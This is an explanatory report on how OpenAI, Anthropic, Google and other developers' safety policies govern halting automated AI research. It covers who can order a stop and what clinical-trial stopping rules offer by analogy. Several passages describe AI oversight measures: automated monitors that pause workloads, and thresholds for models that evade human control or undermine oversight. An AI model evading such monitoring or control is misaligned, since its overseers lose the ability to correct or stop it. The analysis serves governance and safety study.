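The clause is harder to use for self-improvement than for the other categories. Anyone can buy access to a rival's released model and test whether it helps with cyberattacks, but a rival's automated research runs internally on unreleased models, so OpenAI would struggle to confirm rigorously that it existed or that its safeguards were poor. The condition about overall risk should also be difficult to satisfy. If one company has already released a model that helps people make a weapon, a second such model may add little risk. But a second company automating its research adds another set of rapidly advancing models that could go wrong, and pressures the first to move faster.

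Competitors can also affect the outcome less conspicuously. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient for any deployment, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The three conditions do not govern this ordinary assessment, so OpenAI could conclude that existing safeguards are sufficient in light of a rival's model without invoking the clause or announcing an adjustment.

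On paper, OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about responding to competitors. A single careless competitor can remove Anthropic's duty to delay, but OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if they remain stronger than that competitor's. OpenAI wrote this rule to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", yet it could meet the condition by being slightly safer than a very unsafe rival. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

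### How far the text binds OpenAI

Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined whether the framework obliges OpenAI to do anything. They used the concept of affordances, which describes what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving but does not prevent it. Their version of the method, the Mechanisms and Conditions model, classifies a policy by whether it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. The effect can differ from one person to another, and they applied the model separately to OpenAI's leadership, its board and the Safety Advisory Group.

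The paper concludes that OpenAI's framework guarantees no risk mitigation practices. This can be true even where the wording is firm. At the Critical level, the framework's instruction is to "halt further development", which most employees would probably treat as a demand. But OpenAI lists it under "safeguard guidelines" and gives its chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board may reverse a decision but does not have to. For whoever makes the final decision, the halt is therefore closer to a strong request.

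The researchers analysed only OpenAI's April 2025 framework and described their work as a proof of concept. They did not systematically examine how the framework interacts with regulation or international politics, so they could not tell whether outside pressure makes up for its permissive wording. A guarantee is also a demanding standard for a voluntary policy that the company can rewrite, and Anthropic's policy would probably fail it too. An analysis of wording also cannot predict what a company will do. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, although by this analysis nothing in the framework guaranteed that it would.

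### Changes since August 2026

Version 2 appears to have remained in force through late November 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, promised to "evolve" the framework and called for an approach that builds on and extends beyond it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, presented this as a rewrite. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework's thresholds to rate the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. By September 28, OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It has since published more about its safeguards, but apparently no version 3.

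The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it had no models at Critical and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a promise, but the update was supposed to fill the gap that the halt instruction covers. The cybersecurity entry contains almost the same instruction as the one for self-improvement, so Astra was the first case in which OpenAI had to decide what the words meant.

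Some training and evaluation of Astra continued in August under new security requirements, while many other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI then described the safeguards it required for Astra in a web post. If OpenAI treats self-improvement the same way, it could set the missing Critical standard one model at a time, without revising the framework or deciding in advance what safeguards an automated researcher would need.

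OpenAI wrote a much more specific stopping rule. Automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

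This rule specifies several things that the Critical threshold does not: the triggering event, who must respond and the deadline. It also requires the activity to stop if the evidence is still mixed after half an hour. But the rule covers only incidents in individual workloads. It would not apply to a research loop that produced new models faster than anyone could evaluate them, as long as the loop broke no security boundary. OpenAI also does not state what the teams must establish before they restart the activity.

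By November OpenAI had made some stops automatic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides its safeguards among research, internal deployment and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that post, explains that models are trained without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Nine days earlier, according to its *Safety* page, OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. These tools would make a halt quicker to carry out, but they do not determine when OpenAI should order one.

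The September post on safety cases comes closest to a new general condition. A safety case, long used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI wrote that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing "any frontier reinforcement learning training run". If this were binding, a run would stop unless somebody had made the case for continuing it, which would reverse the usual default. For now, OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

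OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its compliance document for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The framework places self-improvement under loss of control, which means the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The highest of three tiers is for a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can evade human control without reliable detection.

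The document gives no explicit condition for halting development. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve "continued development and internal use". This suggests that development should not continue when the risk is unacceptable, but the document explicitly prohibits only deployment. It also mainly covers models that OpenAI releases, though it covers internal use in some cases, when a model might circumvent oversight.

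### Google's research thresholds

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17, 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list five months later. Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. Two of them concern machine-learning research.

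A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when Google has used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates as a result. Google gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for "historical". A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at approximately comparable cost. Anthropic's equivalent threshold allows up to five times the cost, so full automation would reach it earlier than Google's if the first capable systems were expensive to run.

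For each level, Google recommends a degree of protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers from training that a thief would need to run the model. It rates protection on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For acceleration, Google recommends RAND level 3, which may include measures that prevent any one person from getting access alone. For automation, it recommends RAND level 4, with further isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security, but it emphasises that the whole industry would have to adopt this level.

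Unlike many frontier safety policies, Google's explicitly treats automated research as a form of deployment with its own approval step. It classes the use of a model for "automating ML R&D" as a high-risk internal deployment. Once a model reaches either research level, Google may make such a deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" has used a safety case to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

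Under the approval step, Google could refuse to let a model run its research and still continue to train that model. Google writes that it needs adequate deployment safeguards only for external and high-risk internal deployment, "not further development". The only condition on further development is security, and it has wide exceptions. Google may continue below the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Google does not commit anywhere to stopping development because a model has become too good at AI research.

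The acceleration level also has a timing problem. A model reaches it only after Google has used the model to speed up AI development and that speedup is visible in AI progress. By then the research loop has been running for some time, so Google would be seeking approval for something it was already doing. The automation level avoids this problem because Google can, in principle, test whether a model could replace a team before letting it try.

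Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level, to catch models that might cross the level before their next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. If Google finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk remains acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold. It may also use information about how much AI is speeding up Google's own research, which is probably better evidence than a benchmark. But Google requires a full assessment only before a new model's first external release, and a company can use a model in research for months before that.

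Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it is good enough at understanding its surroundings and evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal research use. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the lower thresholds but calls this one's definition "notably vague". The reviewer considers it arguably the most important definition to get right and would like Google to explain how it will assess whether models meet it.

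Google gives competitors less weight in its rules on automated research than in its rules on misuse. When it assesses the misuse of a model, it considers whether other publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. Its corresponding list for automated research omits this comparison and includes the model's own tendencies and past incidents. The omission makes sense because a rival's public chatbot does not make Google's internal research agents safer. Google does consider competitors in the security exceptions, the only provisions that could affect further development.

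### Other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers, none of them Chinese. It is a useful guide to which companies have policies, but it goes out of date quickly. For example, it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the unconditional commitment to pause.

The table entries below for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory describe policies from 2025, which those developers may have revised since. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that builds its own models, wrote its framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. METR's comparison omits better-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

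| Developer and edition | Is automated AI research a named risk? | Does the developer promise to halt development? | What allows a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes, at Critical | A Critical standard for safeguards, which OpenAI must then meet |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Only in two competitor scenarios | A strong safety argument, parity with careful rivals, or loss of the lead |
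| Google, April 2026 | Yes | No; it needs approval for high-risk internal use | None for development; a safety case supports approval of internal use |
| Meta, February 2025 | No; it covers cyber, chemical and biological risks | Yes, if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | Implied: effective mitigation |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | In part, under advanced autonomy | Yes, if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Mitigations that have caught up with the risk |
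| Amazon, February 2025 | Yes | No; it withholds deployment | None for development |
| xAI, August 2025 | No; it covers misuse and loss of control | No; it may shut down a system in an emergency | A more targeted response to the emergency |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Yes | It calls for suspending development, deployment or both past a "red line" | Implied: risk back below the red line |

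Amazon is the clearest case of a developer that names automated research as a risk without promising to halt it. It lists the full automation of AI research among its critical capabilities, but says it would withhold deployment until it has suitable safeguards, which would allow automated research to continue inside the company.

Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta could not mitigate, which on its face is a stronger commitment than Google's. But the promise covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under that edition, Meta could automate its research completely without being required to stop, unless one of the resulting models was also exceptionally good at attacking computer networks or helping people make such weapons.

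## Who can order a stop

A halting condition has no effect unless someone decides that it has been met and orders the stop. Under the published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes that decision, jointly with one other officer at Anthropic. Both companies have a board above the chief executive, but neither policy normally requires the board to agree before work continues.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

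At Anthropic, the company's own specialists first assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. Everything then goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3.4 of the policy gives these two "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development plans that follow. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors.

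The officer also reviews major contracts, receives reports of breaches and decides how to interpret the policy. The officer's duties include approving decisions about model development, so a refusal should be enough to hold up a training run. But the policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive disagrees, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. The officer's veto is much weaker than it appears if the chief executive can replace the officer at will.

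If marginal risk, the argument that other developers would impose most of the danger anyway, plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to continue, the board and the trust must then both approve the Risk Report. This is the only case in which the policy requires the trust's agreement before work can go ahead. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major. The officer interprets the policy, so one of the two people who want to proceed would probably decide whether they needed approval from the board and the trust.

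Timing weakens this check further, because Anthropic can start using a new model internally between Risk Reports. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The policy does not expressly require the board or the trust to approve the interim analysis, so a new model could do weeks of research before either had a formal role in the decision.

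### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company and would choose a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. Anthropic's founders created the trust because they believed AI might soon become immensely powerful, according to the lawyers who helped design it (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

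Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' main careers support his view, although Anthropic lists AI safety among the expertise it wants the trust to have. Trustees with these backgrounds would probably need help to judge a disputed measurement of research automation.

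The trust cannot order anyone to stop training a model. It chooses and removes directors and advises the board and leadership. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it also receives regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, and can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. To force a halt, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. This could work in a dispute that lasted months, but it is poorly suited to a research loop that produces an important result every few days.

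A group that controls most of a board's seats can also lose a vote if one of those seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October 2026, before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The trust controlled four of the seven seats, but one of those was vacant. Ordinary stockholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected the remaining director. If the trust's three directors had voted for a pause and the other three against it, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie, and the pause would have failed.

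The chief executive could not break a tie on a matter in which he had a conflict of interest, and a founder with a large shareholding arguably has a conflict over any costly pause. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares, Anthropic promises the trust's directors a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, a count that includes empty seats. A vacancy could therefore produce the same deadlock again if the tie-breaking rule survived the offering.

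Anthropic must warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes that the warning is meant to let the trust prevent the transfer through its directors. A similar duty to give notice before handing more research to agents would make the trust considerably more useful for stopping that research, but the Responsible Scaling Policy requires only the regular briefings.

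### The founders' share

The October filing created a single Class F share, owned by a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything stockholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Stockholders do not vote on training runs, so the share gives the founders no direct power to stop or restart research. It matters because it affects who sits on the board and who can change the company's rules.

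Before the filing, AI Lab Watch, a site that assesses AI companies' safety practices, complained that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation as of October. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any means of dismantling the trust had to be in its founding agreement, which was not public at the time.

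Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. This fits with another new class of stock, which Anthropic issues to employees other than the founders and which carries a vote only on "certain limited matters". If he is right, the founders and employees could together end a halt imposed by the trust's directors.

The founders are the people best placed to halt automated research, and they have a great deal to lose from a long halt. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Giving away 80% of those shares would still leave each founder with about 48 million. It wouldn't reduce their voting power, because the Class F share has no economic value and new stock cannot dilute it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic also tells investors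 that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it.

The same share could protect a halt from investors. Public stockholders have at most 49.9% of the vote, so they could not replace the founders' directors if a pause hurt the stock price. Amazon and Google hold stock that normally carries no vote. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance stockholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, which gives directors a legal argument for accepting losses. Amodei could probably order an expensive pause and keep his job if the other founders stayed with him.

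If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the public stockholders. Investors could therefore decide a stockholder vote related to a pause if the founders were too divided to form a majority. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

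### OpenAI's advisers, leadership and board

OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the framework, a warning goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or needs closer study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a report on safeguards and makes a recommendation.

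The group can recommend a halt but cannot order one. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and may act without hearing from the group, which the framework says has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who recommends a halt that leadership rejects still depends on leadership for reappointment. The group must also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is sensible for most product launches, but it discourages the group from recommending a general halt.

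The framework has a fast track for sudden dangers. The group handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership, but the chair gains no emergency power to suspend work. OpenAI's on-call teams now have more direct authority than the chair, since they can pause an individual workload themselves. Under the framework, leadership has the final say on larger pauses, such as OpenAI's August 2026 pause of its largest planned reinforcement learning run, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

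The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's leadership. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board can therefore halt development against the chief executive's wishes, a power OpenAI states more explicitly than Anthropic does for its own board. But the committee has no duty to review any particular decision, and leadership need not wait for it to do so. Much of what the committee learns comes from leadership, so it could easily miss a problem that nobody had reported. The framework does not name the committee's members or bar them from having a financial interest in OpenAI.

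The companies also differ in who can change the rules. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the company's policy after consulting the trust, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally apply the policy without the board's consent. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and leadership decides. OpenAI's chief executive could therefore weaken a halting condition without prior board approval, though the board could later reverse the change.

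### Google DeepMind

At Google, "the appropriate governance function" has the power to approve or refuse high-risk automated research. This body is in one respect stronger than OpenAI's board committee, because it can prevent the work by withholding approval, whereas the committee has to step in and try to get a decision reversed.

However, the phrase does not identify a person or a council. An outsider cannot judge from it who could overrule the body or what its members would gain from approving the work.

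### How the bodies compare

The table asks four questions of each body. "Not specified" refers to the policies and filings discussed here.

| Body | Can it stop work alone? | Can anyone overrule it? | Does it gain financially if work continues? | Does it see the evidence first-hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, if they agree | The board, through its general authority over management | The chief executive does; not specified for the officer | They receive the full Risk Report and staff comments |
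| Anthropic's board | Yes, through its general authority | The trust can replace most directors | The two founders on it do | The same documents, usually after the decision |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only by refusing approval in a marginal-risk case | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | No | The same documents, plus briefings |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | Leadership | Not specified | Test reports; it can request deeper studies |
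| OpenAI's leadership | Yes | The board | Not specified | The group's reports and recommendations |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Yes, by reversing a decision | Not specified | Not specified | Largely through leadership |
| Google's "governance function" | It can refuse approval for use in research | Not specified | Not specified | It reviews a safety case |

The trust is the only body here with a clear rule against financial interest, and it has one of the weakest powers to stop work. Anthropic similarly bars the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial stake in the company, but it does not apply this rule to the two people who make the decision.

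None of these bodies has a published duty to examine the underlying experiments or agent logs itself, whereas a clinical trial's data monitoring committee reviews the results as they accumulate. A board member may see only a summary of a staff report on tests that agents helped run. An error or deliberate omission in the test results could therefore go unnoticed at every level of review.

### Reporting a breach

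Staff who work with the models every day may notice a problem that never reaches a formal report. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously or by name, to a choice of recipients that includes the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public.

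The policy promises protection from retaliation for people who report, but does not specify how this would work or who would investigate if an employee were demoted after complaining. Anthropic separately commits not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, to prevent current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public or revealing that such an agreement exists. This commitment does not mention ordinary duties of confidentiality, which could still make it risky to publish the evidence behind a concern.

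Employees can report only what they can see. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, the policy entitled everyone with regular clearance to the complete version. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share that widely, especially as the company grew. The restriction is a reasonable security measure, but it leaves fewer people able to notice that an important fact is missing.

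OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework, or about how the company implements it, through a separate Raising Concerns Policy. They can also ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though access to highly sensitive information may be limited. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports and to correct substantiated breaches. The framework itself does not mention retaliation or require the company to tell the board about a report.

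These channels work best when a company has clearly broken a rule. An Anthropic researcher who thought automated research had become too dangerous might have no breach to report, because the policy requires a delay in only two unusual competitive situations. The researcher could still object internally or speak publicly, but bad judgement without noncompliance would not trigger the formal duty to investigate.

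### Restarts and a chief executive at fault

Neither company's policy has a separate procedure for approving a restart, so whoever decides on development plans probably also decides when to resume them. At OpenAI that is leadership, and at Anthropic it is the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is reasonable for a halt they ordered themselves, but much less so for one that someone else imposed.

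If OpenAI's board reversed a decision to continue training, the framework would not expressly require leadership to get the board's consent before starting again, although the board could include that condition in its order. At Anthropic, if the trust refused to approve a Risk Report, the chief executive and the officer could revise the report to rely less on marginal risk, then argue that they no longer needed approval. The policy also does not specify whether work already under way must stop while the board and the trust consider a report.

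The hardest case is a chief executive who hides evidence or ignores the policy. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for controls that bind even a chief executive. Its own reporting rules, however, guarantee that a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can reach a board member but do not guarantee this for a complaint about the chief executive. A board can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive, and the trust can replace most of Anthropic's board, but each would first have to learn of the problem. Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, is the chief executive's sister.

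OpenAI's board could reverse a dishonest chief executive's decision, but the framework does not require the chief executive to step aside while the board investigates. Until the board acted, the chief executive could still appoint the Safety Advisory Group and reject its advice.

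## Stopping rules in clinical trials and what carries over

At an AI company, the person who decides whether research has become too dangerous usually has a lot to gain if it continues. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar conflict for decades. A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or a comparison, often a placebo or the standard treatment, and the results come in over months or years. If the treatment is killing people, the trial should stop early. But the company or agency responsible for the trial (the sponsor) may have spent years on the drug, and the doctors giving it may believe it works.

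In 1967 a group advising the US National Institutes of Health proposed that a formal committee review a trial's results as they accumulated. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, justifies such committees in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) by noting that people closely involved in a trial may not be fully objective about it. Modern trials combine such a committee with a statistical rule. Before the first patient enrols, researchers write down when someone will look at the results and how strong the evidence must be to justify stopping.

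### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Patients who take a useless drug will still do slightly better or worse by luck than patients who don't take it. Researchers usually call a difference significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, written p < 0.05. If they test only once, at the end of the trial, a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect.

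If researchers instead test the accumulating data five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. Five tests on separate groups of patients would raise it to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226). The increase is smaller within a single trial because each test includes all the patients from earlier tests, so the results are correlated.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which patients in both groups had the same 30% chance of success. When each group had 143 patients, 45 in one and 29 in the other had successful outcomes, a significant difference (p = 0.042). By the end, with about 355 patients in each group, the gap was still 16 patients but no longer significant (p = 0.212). Stopping the trial at the earlier point would have produced a false positive.

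### Three boundaries

To keep the overall risk of a false positive near 5%, researchers need a stricter test at some or all of the looks at the data. They set a stopping boundary, often as a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error. A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05, and larger scores are stronger evidence.

Stuart Pocock's method uses the same boundary at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's starts very high and falls as information accumulates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the general form: Pocock's boundary is a constant, whereas O'Brien and Fleming's is a constant divided by the square root of the information collected so far. In both cases statisticians choose the constant that gives the overall error rate they want. For five equally spaced looks, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at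 look number k is

2.04 × √(5/k).

The Haybittle–Peto method is simpler. It requires p < 0.001 at every interim look and applies the ordinary test at the end.

| Share of results in | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 4.56 (p = 0.000005) | 3.29 (p = 0.001) |
| 40% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 3.23 (p = 0.001) | 3.29 (p = 0.001) |
| 60% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.63 (p = 0.008) | 3.29 (p = 0.001) |
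| 80% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.28 (p = 0.023) | 3.29 (p = 0.001) |
| 100% | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.04 (p = 0.041) | 1.96 (p = 0.05) |

Pocock's boundary makes it much easier to stop early but sets a stricter threshold for the final analysis, so a final result of p = 0.03 would be significant under the other two methods but not under his. The Haybittle–Peto method lets the overall false-positive rate rise slightly above 5%, but to no more than 5.4%, the sum of the risks from the five analyses (4 × 0.1% + 5%). Ciolino and colleagues consider the O'Brien–Fleming boundaries perhaps the most intuitive, because they require very strong evidence early, when there is little information, and end close to the usual threshold.

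### Spending the error allowance

These methods assume a fixed timetable, but committees can't always meet when exactly 40% of the results are in. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the permitted error, called alpha, as a budget. Researchers decide in advance how much of it they may have spent by any point in the trial. The boundary at each look then depends on how much they have already spent and how much more has become available.

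*An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* describes spending functions that imitate the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. Take a budget of 2.5% for wrongly concluding that a treatment helps, which is half of the usual 5% for errors in either direction. If t is the fraction of the planned information collected so far, the amounts spent by that point are

Pocock type: 0.025 × ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

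O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(2.24/√t)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. A quarter of the way through, at t = 0.25, the Pocock-type function has released 0.89 percentage points of the 2.5, and the O'Brien–Fleming type less than a thousandth of one point. If this is the first look, the boundaries are z-scores of 2.37 and 4.33.

Researchers can add or move a look because they committed to the function and not to particular dates. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* confirms that, with this commitment, the number and timing of looks can change during a trial. However, the calculation assumes that nobody schedules an extra look because the results seem promising.

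### The same result under different rules

A Brazilian trial of thrombectomy, the physical removal of a clot from the brain after a stroke, shows how much the choice of boundary matters. Ciolino and colleagues report that the researchers planned to enrol 690 patients and look at the results after 25%, 50% and 75% of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. At the first look, with 174 patients, the odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with thrombectomy as without it. The 95% confidence interval was 1.30 to 3.88, which gives a z-score of about 2.9.

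The trial's own rule required a one-sided p-value below 0.0125 at this interim analysis, equivalent to a z-score above about 2.24. The observed z-score was 2.9, so the researchers stopped the trial. A Pocock-type function, with a threshold of 2.37, would also have stopped it. An O'Brien–Fleming-type function, with a threshold of 4.33, would have let it continue, as would the Haybittle–Peto threshold of 3.29.

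Continuing to the second look would have meant following another 171 patients, about half of them without thrombectomy. If the procedure works as well as it appeared to, some of the patients who went without it would have been left with avoidable disabilities. But if the early result was partly luck, stopping would have left an exaggerated estimate in the medical literature. No formula can settle which risk is worse, so the researchers had to decide that when they chose the stopping boundary, before they knew which answer they would prefer.

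Trials that stop early for benefit do tend to exaggerate it. In a review published in *JAMA* in 2010, Bassler and colleagues compared 91 of these trials with 424 trials that had addressed the same questions without stopping early. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with treatment divided by the risk without it) was 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped. For instance, where the other trials found a 20% reduction in risk, a relative risk of 0.8, a trial that stopped early would typically have reported a 43% reduction:

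0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57.

The overstatement was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, and a formal stopping rule did not remove it. A stopping boundary limits how often an ineffective treatment appears to work, but a trial is still more likely to cross it when chance has inflated the estimate. The comparison probably exaggerates the bias somewhat, because excluding every trial that stopped early also removes some of the highest results from the comparison group. In the thrombectomy trial, the estimate rose only from 2.24 to 2.28 when the researchers included all 221 patients already enrolled, but this is weak reassurance because most of those patients were in both analyses.

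Researchers can also set futility boundaries for stopping a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied several designs to the results of a real trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The measure was the hazard ratio, the rate at which patients got worse or died relative to the comparison group, so lower was better. At the second look, the trial continued under an O'Brien–Fleming design, with a ratio of 0.87 and a futility limit of 0.88. It stopped under a Pocock design, with a ratio of 0.88 and a limit of 0.85, although the treatment had performed almost identically. The two designs also had different planned sample sizes, 702 patients in one and 838 in the other.

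### Why the bar for harm is lower

Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, a protocol for testing the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine alongside an HIV treatment, used a Pocock-type stopping boundary for serious adverse events and an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary for benefit. At the first of three looks at the data, the boundary was a z-score of 2.37 for harm and 4.33 for benefit. The protocol explains that the study's purpose was not to prove definitive harm. Researchers need convincing proof that a drug works to persuade doctors to adopt it, but they can stop giving it to volunteers on weaker evidence that it is dangerous.

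In the 1980s, doctors were giving the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which many doctors took as a sign that they would prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo, enrolling only patients in whom the drugs had suppressed the beats. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the investigators' 1989 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The investigators stopped both drugs. They kept a third drug, moricizine, in the trial until 1991, then stopped it too.

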